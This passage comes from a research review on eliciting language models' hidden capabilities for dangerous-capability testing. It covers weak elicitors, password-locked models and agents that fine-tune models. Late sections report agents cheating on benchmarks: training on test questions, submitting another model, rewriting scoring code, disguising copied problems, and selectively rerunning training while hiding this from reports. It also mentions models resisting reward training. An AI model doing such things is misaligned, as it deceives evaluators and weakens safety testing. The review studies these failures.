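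The shortfall on hard HotpotQA questions has two possible explanations. Qwen3-8B may be unable to solve the remaining questions with any scaffold the search allowed, or a suitable scaffold may exist that Opus 5 did not write. The difference matters for dangerous-capability tests, which rely heavily on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because Opus 5 was the elicitor in every search. Their comparison with Qwen3-32B doesn't settle it either, because it tests a larger model with a basic scaffold rather than Qwen3-8B with a better one.

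Several results suggest that the target model constrains coverage. Opus 5 is far stronger than Qwen3-8B, and neither extra practice on hard questions nor looser limits on the scaffold improved coverage. When Kim and colleagues allowed 12 model calls and 12 searches per question, average pass@128 over all questions was 87.2%, compared with 87.8% when they allowed 4 calls and 2 searches.

A weak target can also fail to use good instructions. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B opened the reusable instructions in its scaffold in only 25% of its attempts at a set of practical tasks, and followed them in 14% of those. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 96% and 76%. This failure would probably matter less when the target is stronger than the elicitor, so the quality of the elicitor's ideas could matter more.

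The search objective may also have contributed. Meta-Harness searched for scaffolds with high average scores, and the candidate with the best pass@1 on HotpotQA was not the one with the best pass@128. The search can therefore discard an elicitor's scaffold that lets the model solve new tasks if its average score is too low. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping candidates that succeed on different hard tasks.

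To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the elicitor, from models weaker than the target to models much stronger, and keep the target, starting scaffold, search tasks, budget and scorer the same. They would run several searches with each elicitor and measure pass@k on new hard tasks. If coverage rose with the elicitor's skill, the weaker elicitors were limiting the target's coverage. If it levelled off among the strongest elicitors, the limit would more likely be the target or the search space, though strong elicitors might all miss the same idea. Testing a scaffold written by a human expert would help check for that.

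Existing comparisons use only parts of this design. Lin and colleagues included elicitors weaker than their targets but measured average success, as did *HarnessOpt-Bench*. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) used five elicitors with Qwen3.5-Plus as the target, but did so in order to compare two search methods, and the new method did better with all five elicitors.

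The full experiment would need many more hard questions than 41. Reliably detecting a difference between 73% and 78% would take about 1,200 questions per system, or fewer if every system answered the same ones. But the number of runs is feasible. Kim and colleagues used about 1.5 million runs to test 40 candidates on 300 questions, with 128 attempts per question. Five elicitors with three searches each would produce 15 final scaffolds, and testing those on 800 hard questions with 128 attempts per question would take about the same number of runs.

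## Fine-tuning on data or rewards from a weaker model

Prompts and scaffolds leave the target's weights unchanged, so they miss any ability that the target shows only after further training. An elicitor that can fine-tune the target can also write *demonstrations*, which are worked examples for the target to imitate, or give *rewards*, which are scores for the target's own attempts, so that training makes the successful ones more likely. A weak elicitor's mistakes in demonstrations become part of the training data, but if it only gives rewards, the target has to find the good answers itself.

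### Why imitation seems to cap the target

Fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts the weights to make the elicitor's answers more probable. It minimises

−Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a task, y is the elicitor's answer and p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives that answer. A target that learned to copy perfectly would repeat every mistake, and its score would equal the elicitor's own, s(E, M) = c(E). The strong claim, which fails for prompts and scaffolds, is therefore much more plausible for imitation. Training on a weak elicitor's answers could even make a capable target worse.

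Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the elicitor makes. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions and gets a random 20% of them wrong. The target cannot predict which ones, so its best option is to give the right answer a probability of 80%. Its most probable answer is then always right, even though 20% of the answers it was trained on were wrong. But if the elicitor gets every question with a double negative wrong, the target can learn that pattern and will probably copy it.

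The outcome of fine-tuning also depends on what the target model already knows. If it can already tell right answers from wrong ones, it may learn to give right answers more easily than it learns to reproduce the weaker model's peculiar errors.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested how far a target model can surpass a weaker elicitor after training on the elicitor's outputs. The title is their term for the target surpassing the elicitor in this way. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pre-training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude.

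For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, which gives its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

PGR = (s(E, M) − c(E)) / (ceiling − c(E))

If the elicitor scores 60%, the target scores 70% after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. If the target imitated the elicitor perfectly, it would also score 60%, and the PGR would be zero.

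The larger models almost always outscored their elicitors, but the share of the gap they recovered varied widely.

| Task | Weakest elicitors | Stronger elicitors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | More than 20% | Often above 50% with the largest targets |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero | Above 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Almost never above 20% |

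On the language tasks and in chess, the target recovered a larger share of the gap when the elicitor was stronger. A stronger elicitor also starts from a higher score of its own, so the target's final score rose for both reasons, as the graded claim predicts. In chess, larger targets recovered a smaller share of the gap when the elicitor stayed the same. An evaluator who uses the same elicitor on each new model may therefore recover a smaller share of the gap as models get larger.

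The targets copied some of their elicitors' mistakes, since they agreed with the elicitors more often than the elicitors were right. Larger targets copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so. When the elicitor was much weaker than the target, the target's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the elicitor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

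Changing the training objective helped more. Burns and colleagues added a term that strengthens the target's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the elicitor's labels. With the smallest elicitor and the largest target, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. A better training method can make up for much of an elicitor's weakness, as a better optimiser did for prompts. However, no method worked on every task, and this one slightly hurt smaller targets. The team also checked their results against correct answers many times while developing the methods, which an evaluator without those answers could not do.

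### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues used a different design, in which they hid an ability of known size and then tried to recover it. A *password-locked model* performs well only when its prompt contains a password. The design can also help to calibrate an evaluator's methods. They built and tested the models in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a capable model to do a task well. (For multiple-choice questions, they used the correct answers instead of a fine-tuned model's.)
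2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate it, so that the weaker one makes a real but poor attempt.
3. Train the capable model to give strong answers when the password is present and to imitate the weak model otherwise.
4. Fine-tune the locked model without the password and see how much of its ability returns.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, a different sentence replaced the password, so the model had to learn the exact password rather than react to any odd remark.

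| Task | Problems | Capable model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

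On the three tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because its single-letter answers carry much less information than full solutions. In programming, maths and MMLU, the recovered score came close to the score with the password.

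The exception was explaining errors in code, where training on the reference explanations left a large gap but training on demonstrations from the capable model itself closed it. Greenblatt and colleagues think the target could not imitate the reference explanations well. If so, good demonstrations can fail when they differ too much from what the target would naturally write.

Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked others. Training on maths problems of one difficulty level restored performance at the other levels, and the effect usually held even when each subject had its own password. This could help a weak elicitor that can solve only the easier problems.

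When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, the elicitor was far stronger than the target. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, which is weaker than the target is when given its password. The trained target outperformed Llama 7B, which contradicts the strong claim, but it often remained far below its own hidden ability, even with more demonstrations. Because the target and training procedure were the same as with the good demonstrations, this is strong evidence that a weak elicitor can lower a measured score.

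According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it evaluated the model in 2024 for risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They remark that the Llama 7B result weakens conclusions from such a test, since a low score might reflect the earlier model's limits. Their experiment cannot show how much Anthropic's scores understated Claude 3's capability, because the gap between the two versions of Claude may have been much smaller or larger than the one they studied.

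Natural hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these planted ones. The researchers had trained the capable model to do each task well shortly before locking it, which probably made the ability easier to recover. They partly tested this concern on small models trained to apply sequences of simple functions. Models that had the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still few in total. On two of the four main tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, so a small part of the recovery may be an artefact of how the researchers built the lock.

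*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a more robust lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompts still brought out the hidden ability, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it. But fine-tuning can be less effective when the training data is poor, as the Llama 7B result shows.

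### Rewards depend on an occasional success

An evaluator without good demonstrations may still recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. One of their methods, expert iteration, ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts, choosing at random among ties.

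The effect of a training round depends heavily on the model's starting success rate. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a round produces about six correct answers. These make up about 10% of the 64 answers the model trains on, ten times their share of its own output. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, about 94% of rounds produce no correct answers, and in those rounds the model trains only on failures.

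The experiments followed this pattern. Rewards restored most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code errors, but much less in maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solved the problems. Models locked to produce random text did not recover. The reinforcement-learning results of Zhang, Neubig and Yue also fit the pattern, since their models learned to solve longer problems only after training on problems they could already solve occasionally.

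If a verifier gives the rewards, the elicitor's own ability to solve the tasks no longer matters directly, and the main limit is the target's chance of finding a correct answer by itself. A weak elicitor can still improve that chance. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a model of intermediate skill, and then switched to rewards. The combination often reached a high score in fewer steps than rewards alone. The best time to switch was earlier than the model's test scores indicated, so an evaluator could easily spend too long training on the weaker model's answers.

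Training against a weak judge can also backfire because, as in scaffold search, more optimisation against a faulty score can make the result worse. In one programming experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating of each answer replaced the automatic reward. Training went faster at first, but performance eventually declined because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

Real hidden abilities may produce fewer successes for training to reinforce. The weak models in these experiments had learned to imitate good answers, however badly, so most locked models succeeded at least sometimes. A real model might never show the ability during training. Researchers also showed in 2026 that a model can learn to resist reward-based training by avoiding the successful behaviour that training would reinforce.

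### Reasoning from smaller models

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used newer models than the Llama 7B experiments and studied long, step-by-step reasoning. Their elicitors were small Qwen2.5 models already trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Each elicitor wrote one solution to every problem in a competition maths dataset, and a larger model without that training learned to imitate the solutions. The researchers tried training on all the solutions, only the correct ones, or only the incorrect ones.

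The paper reports that this recovered close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. That figure comes from one benchmark and one pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter elicitor with a 7-billion-parameter target, and was reached only when the researchers discarded incorrect solutions. Their measure is the same as PGR, except that the ceiling is the target's score after reinforcement learning.

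Both measures use the elicitor's score as the baseline, rather than the target's. An evaluator needs the *capture fraction*, the share of the gap between the target's untrained score and its best achievable score that the elicitor closes. This can differ sharply from either measure. On the maths benchmark, the untrained target scored 60.2%, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 80.2%. In the last column, 80.2% is used as the best achievable score.

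| Elicitor and solutions used | Elicitor's score | Target's score after training | Gap recovered, as reported | Capture fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, all solutions | 32.2% | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B, correct only | 32.2% | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B, all solutions | 59.0% | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B, correct only | 59.0% | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |

After training on all the solutions from the 0.5B model, the target recovered 41% of the reported gap, but its score fell by 8.2 points because it had learned to imitate a much worse model. An evaluator who compared scores before and after training would discard the run, but one who looked only at the reported measure would count it as a partial success.

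Keeping only correct solutions made a large difference with the weakest elicitor, whose solutions then raised the target model's score by 9 points. But this filtering requires the correct answers, so the result depends partly on a verifier. An agent running the whole process would have to decide to use such a filter itself.

The 1.5B elicitor was also hardly weaker than its target. It scored 59.0% against the target's 60.2% on this benchmark, and averaged 30.9% against 30.7% across all five benchmarks. In some other pairings, the elicitor was clearly stronger than the target was before training. For example, a 7B elicitor scored 77.8%, while its 14B target scored 62.2%. The elicitors were smaller than their targets and weaker than the targets could become with training, but some were not weaker than the untrained targets. The 0.5B results are therefore a better guide to what a really weak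 elicitor can do.

The content of the elicitor's solutions mattered more than its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared the 1.5B model with a 32B model that had not learned to reason at length. The 32B model scored 42.5% on a set of competition problems, and the 1.5B model scored 27.5%. Yet on the main maths benchmark, the 7B target reached 71.2% after training on the 1.5B model's solutions and only 67.2% after training on the 32B model's. Training on LIMO, a published set of high-quality worked solutions, brought the target to 70.4%.

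The target's maths score rose from 60.2% to 70.2% even when it trained only on solutions by the 1.5B model that ended in a wrong answer. In one example, the target's answer before training was 307 tokens long and wrong. The 1.5B model's answer was 1,038 tokens long and wrong because of a calculation error. After training, the target wrote a 984-token answer with a similar structure and got it right. It seems to have learned to work through problems step by step while relying on its own arithmetic.

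For a 32B target, replacing the 1.5B elicitor with a 7B one improved the maths score by 11.4%, but replacing the 7B elicitor with a 32B one added only 0.4%. This supports a limited version of the null claim, in which the elicitor's skill stops mattering once it is good enough.

These gains may be smaller with current models, whose starting scores already include the benefit of long reasoning. The capabilities left to elicit may be specialised knowledge or difficult judgements, where a weak elicitor's solutions are less useful. Some of the measured gains also probably came from learning the answer format, since the untrained 7B model scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options.

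### When nobody can supply correct answers

On the hardest tasks, the elicitor may be unable to write good demonstrations or recognise good answers. Two approaches are meant to work without these abilities. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no outside labels and searches for answers that are mutually consistent according to the target. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* trains the target on easy tasks with known answers, in the hope that the training carries over to harder ones.

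Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests made both approaches look too reliable. Using data closer to what an evaluator would meet in practice, they tested how well prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) could judge whether statements were true. They ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

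A method may pick up a pattern in the data that is more noticeable than whether an answer is true. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, although the prompt had asked which were factually correct.

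Dangerous behaviour is also rare in real data. The researchers tested how well each method could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on a set in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured the chance that a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Only easy-to-hard training with the 70B model exceeded 75%, reaching 87%. The same method reached 67% with the 8B model.

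The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions with no objective answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, their scores for the opinions were about as extreme as those for the maths.

Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures can go unnoticed. An evaluator would use these methods where there are no correct answers to check against, and so couldn't tell that a method had sorted the data by the wrong feature. Combining the two approaches, or many probes, helped in some cases but not reliably.

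The study did not include fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods of Burns and colleagues, so it does not show that those fail in the same way. But the confidence term in that earlier work resembles some of the methods the study tested, and could strengthen a wrong pattern as easily as a right one. The easy-to-hard results also contrast with those from the password-locked models, where training on one difficulty level unlocked the rest. In that experiment, the easy and hard problems came from the same set, and the target had recently been trained on both.

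### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Risk depends partly on whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. An attacker with little data and computing power could bring out an existing ability, but may need much more of both to teach a new one.

The *excess description length* (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues can help to tell the two apart. As before, it adds up how far the model's error on each new training example exceeds the finished model's average error L:

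EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

In bits, ℓᵢ is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the i-th answer before training on it. Less probable answers therefore take more bits.

If the answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero however long it trains.

One of the paper's toy cases shows how little information elicitation can need. A model that can do arithmetic may not know whether the user wants "What is 2 + 2?" answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of answer, and one example shows which is right. The first answer then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model gets everything right from then on, L is zero and the EDL is 3 bits, whether it sees one example or a hundred.

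Suppose instead that a model has to learn 1,000 unrelated facts, each with eight possible answers, and is trained on them in random order. It starts with the same one-in-eight chance of being right. The first answer again takes 3 bits, but it helps with only one fact in 1,000. The next answer still takes 2.997 bits on average, so the EDL is only 0.003 bits. By the time the model has learned every fact, the EDL is about 3,000 bits. Accuracy rises from 12.5% to 100% in both cases, but the second model has learned a thousand times as much information.

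The two cases also differ in how the information absorbed per example changes as training examples are added. In the first, it falls steadily from 3 bits after one example to 0.03 after 100. In the second, it rises from 0.003 bits to about 0.14 over the same range, because each fact the model learns makes more of the later questions predictable. Donoway and colleagues propose this difference as a sign of whether training is eliciting a capability or teaching one.

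Experiments with real models support the idea. *Bits That Count* (2026) tested several model families on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In a more direct test, Donoway and colleagues found that teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

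A related approach counts how many parameters must change to elicit a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and some tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. Such small changes can store little new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

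Neither approach removes the problem of a weak elicitor. EDL measures how well the target has learned to predict the answers in the training data. If those answers come from a weaker model, EDL includes what the target has learned about that model's mistakes, and a low value does not show that the demonstrations brought out everything the target could do. The theory also covers only imitation so far, and not training with rewards, which an evaluator is most likely to use when the target is more capable than any available elicitor.

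## Agents that run the whole fine-tuning process

A coding agent can also run the whole fine-tuning process. The evaluator gives it a test, a limited amount of computing time and a base model, which has been trained only on raw text. The agent finds or writes training data, chooses a training method, runs it, works out why the trained model still fails and tries again. A training run can take hours, so the agent gets far fewer trials than in a prompt search.

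*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found public programming data, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. It had misjudged how long this would take. Training would have needed nearly 15 hours, and the agent lost more than half its time when the run timed out after almost six. With under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run, but the trained model would not load until the agent found a missing configuration file. This version solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

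### Small base models and a ten-hour limit

In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU to fine-tune a base model for a benchmark. The paper tests every combination of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, 28 in total. The agent has internet access but gets no starter code or data. It may run the benchmark while it works, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. All the agents were far stronger than the models they trained.

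The table gives averages across the four base models. "Few-shot" means the prompt included a few solved examples, with no training. The last column is for the versions that the models' own developers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Base model, standard prompt | Base model, few-shot | Claude Opus 4.6 as elicitor | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
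| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

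Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March 2026, tripling the base models' average score but reaching less than half of the developers' score. It beat few-shot prompting (putting a few examples in the prompt) by only 5.1 points. The function-calling benchmark alone contributed about 5.5 points to that lead, so on the other six benchmarks combined, its training did slightly worse than few-shot prompting.

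Much of the early gain came from formatting. The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily, by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

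Agents did best on narrow targets with a clear score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Google had trained a general assistant, whereas the agent could sacrifice every other ability to score well on one test. The developers' scores therefore understate what these models could reach on a single task.

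### How far the gap had closed by November 2026

The benchmark weights each test by 1/(dᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the base model's score on test i and dᵢ is the score of the developers' version. With these weights, an agent's overall score S gives

(S − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

which is exactly the average, over the seven tests, of the share of the gap that the agent closed. It equals the capture fraction if the developers' score counts as the best achievable. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap in March. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the ICML conference reports 27.9% for the best agent, which is 47% of the gap.

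Two papers from November 2026 report much higher scores. *TrainExplorer* (2026) divides the work among several agents, all running the model GLM-5.2. One plans the search using a library of more than 300 research papers on training. The others propose, carry out and assess experiments, changing one part of the process at a time so they can tell what caused a gain. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead trains the elicitor. Gao, Yu and colleagues built 281 practice tasks, mostly from research papers, and had leading models fine-tune targets on them. They kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and improved the target, then trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate those sessions.

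| Elicitor | Overall score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on RSI-Dojo | 16.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on RSI-Dojo | 30.0% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 36.4% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | 72% |

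The conditions differed slightly, as Gao and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek and the Qwen models, used a less powerful chip and downloaded suitable datasets in advance. Even so, the share of the gap closed by the best agents roughly doubled in eight months. TrainExplorer beat the developers on function calling, scoring 92%. It closed at least 63% of the gap on four other tests, 49% on creative writing and 35% on competition maths.

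These figures probably slightly overestimate the capture fraction. The true ceiling on each task may be higher than the developers' score, as it is for function calling. TrainExplorer also chose its final model by its score on the benchmark itself, which favours lucky results, although it then ran the chosen model three more times and reported the average.

### What separates a good agent from a poor one

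Agents given the same target models and time limit got very different results. In the March tests, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in the same program, slightly less than the base models scored without fine-tuning. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model. This is strong evidence that a target's measured score rises with its elicitor's skill.

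General ability does not guarantee that skill. Qwen3.5-9B is larger and newer than all four base models, and almost certainly better at the benchmark tasks. Yet it completed a valid training run in only 10 of the 28 combinations and improved the target in one. After practice on RSI-Dojo, it improved the target in 15. For the larger Qwen model, the number rose from 11 to 26. As with the small model that learned to write maths prompts, practice at eliciting made up for much of their weakness.

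Agents often make simple mistakes that can cause a target to look incapable. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often left the setting for the end-of-answer marker unchanged, so the trained model kept writing after it should have stopped. Other agents trained repeatedly on tiny datasets, or switched from one recipe to another without reading any of the target's failed answers. GPT-5.4 ran nearly three times as many training rounds as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but finished ten points lower. Only 19% of GPT-5.4's rounds improved on its earlier results, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

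Agents also tend to settle on the first method they try. Every agent in the March tests relied mainly on imitation of worked examples, and only Claude models added reinforcement learning. In a HumanEval run reported in *TrainExplorer*, Claude Code reached its best score after about 4.3 hours, then spent the remaining time adjusting its mixture of examples without improving the score. Claude Code changed its training objective or data source 9.5% of the time from one training run to the next, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer. Removing the planning stage and its library lowered TrainExplorer's score on Qwen3-1.7B from 37.8% to 32.5%.

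The eliciting agent can itself be under-elicited, because its performance depends on its scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% as an elicitor in OpenAI's Codex program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. GLM-5.2 scored 7.3 points higher in TrainExplorer than in Claude Code. An evaluator who sets up the eliciting agent badly will therefore underestimate the target model too, even if the agent's model is capable.

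### Skill, computing power and new abilities

The developers started from the same base models as the agents, so those models were capable of the developers' higher scores. The agents' shortfall must come from how they trained the models and what resources they had. Developers typically spend thousands of GPU-hours on fine-tuning, and expert teams refine the process over many attempts, so an agent with ten hours on one GPU might fall short however skilled it is.

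The later results show that computing power explains only part of the gap. In March, the best agent was 27.9 points below the developers' versions. By November, TrainExplorer had closed 15.8 of those points with the same base models and the same budget. More than half of the original gap therefore came from how the agents used their budget, apart from whatever newer public datasets and helper models contributed. Extra time would have done little for some of the earlier agents. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, the agents often finished before ten. The remaining 12 points could reflect a lack of computing power, skill or both.

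A harder objection is that the developers may have taught their models to do things the base models could not. Those models' scores would then overstate how much capability there was to elicit. This matters less for the elicitation gap as defined here, which allows any feasible preparation, including training, than for estimates of what the base model could already do. The gain from few-shot prompting is clearly elicitation, but the rise from about 5% to 29% in competition maths is much harder to classify. PostTrainBench scores only the finished model, so it cannot separate elicited capability from newly taught capability.

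Some agents clearly did more than elicit capabilities the target already had. In ten runs, six of them on medical advice or creative writing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a larger model write training material for the target. The benchmark's rules allow this, and Gao and colleagues warn that it is a relatively simple way to raise a score. It also requires a teacher stronger than the target. An evaluator testing the strongest model available has no such teacher and would have to use demonstrations from a weaker model or rewards. PostTrainBench therefore shows how much even strong elicitors miss with weak targets, but how much a weak elicitor would miss with a strong target has not yet been tested at this scale.

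### When the agent inflates the score

An eliciting agent can also make the target look better than it is by training it on test material. Rank and colleagues had another AI agent inspect each run's code for forbidden data and models. In one round of tests, the inspecting agent raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the target would memorise them. Kimi K2.5, after its own attempts produced garbage, submitted the developers' finished version of Qwen3-1.7B instead. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent rewrote the scoring code.

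Other cases looked more like mistakes. The function-calling benchmark is available online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it, often without recognising that it held the test questions. Opus 4.6 used a public collection of programming exercises that included some from HumanEval. It also looked up which function-calling questions the target model had failed and wrote new examples aimed at those failures. A good elicitor should do something close to this with practice questions, but here they were also the final test. A hidden test set, like the one in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, would make the same behaviour harmless.

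Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Their results are mixed, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The inspecting agent can also miss violations or report false ones, so the true rate of violations is uncertain.

When the inspector flagged a run, the benchmark gave it the base model's score. This penalty is fair in a contest between agents, but it is a poor way to measure the target model's capability because it replaces a score that is too high with one that is almost certainly too low. An evaluator would do better to discard the run and repeat it.

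### Methods the agent has never seen

The agents in PostTrainBench could look up established techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the agents did not know the useful technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

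On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results without using any test data, by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An evaluator who read only the reports would have credited the new methods with gains that were due to luck.

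Knowing about SDPO was not enough for the agents to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score among the agents by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when the researchers gave it the paper. The agents thus had trouble carrying out a known method as well as inventing one.

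The test covers only one invention and a few agents, and the elicitors were almost certainly much stronger than the model they trained. Still, it suggests that an older model used as the elicitor is unlikely to reinvent a technique published after its training, which is a risk if that technique is the best way to bring out a new model's abilities. A library of recent papers, like TrainExplorer's, partly addresses this, but the elicitor still has to make the technique work.

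## How weak elicitation lowers measured dangerous capability

Whether an elicitor writes prompts, builds scaffolds or runs the training, it may recover only part of what the target can do. How far this lowers a dangerous-capability score depends on the share it recovers and on how much there was to recover:

measured score = s₀ + κ(s* − s₀)

If s₀ is the target's score without elicitation, s* is its best achievable score and κ is the capture fraction, the measured score is too low by (1 − κ)(s* − s₀). The capture fraction is 0 for an elicitor that adds nothing, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one that lowers the score, like the 0.5B model whose solutions lowered a larger model's maths score by 8 points.

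### How a dangerous model can pass

Suppose a model scores 20% without elicitation and could reach 60%, and its developer treats 50% as the danger threshold. If elicitation achieves 67% of the possible gain (a capture fraction, κ, of 0.67), the model scores 46.8% and the developer judges it safe. At κ = 0.9, the same model scores 56% and exceeds the threshold. The score reaches the threshold at κ = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75.

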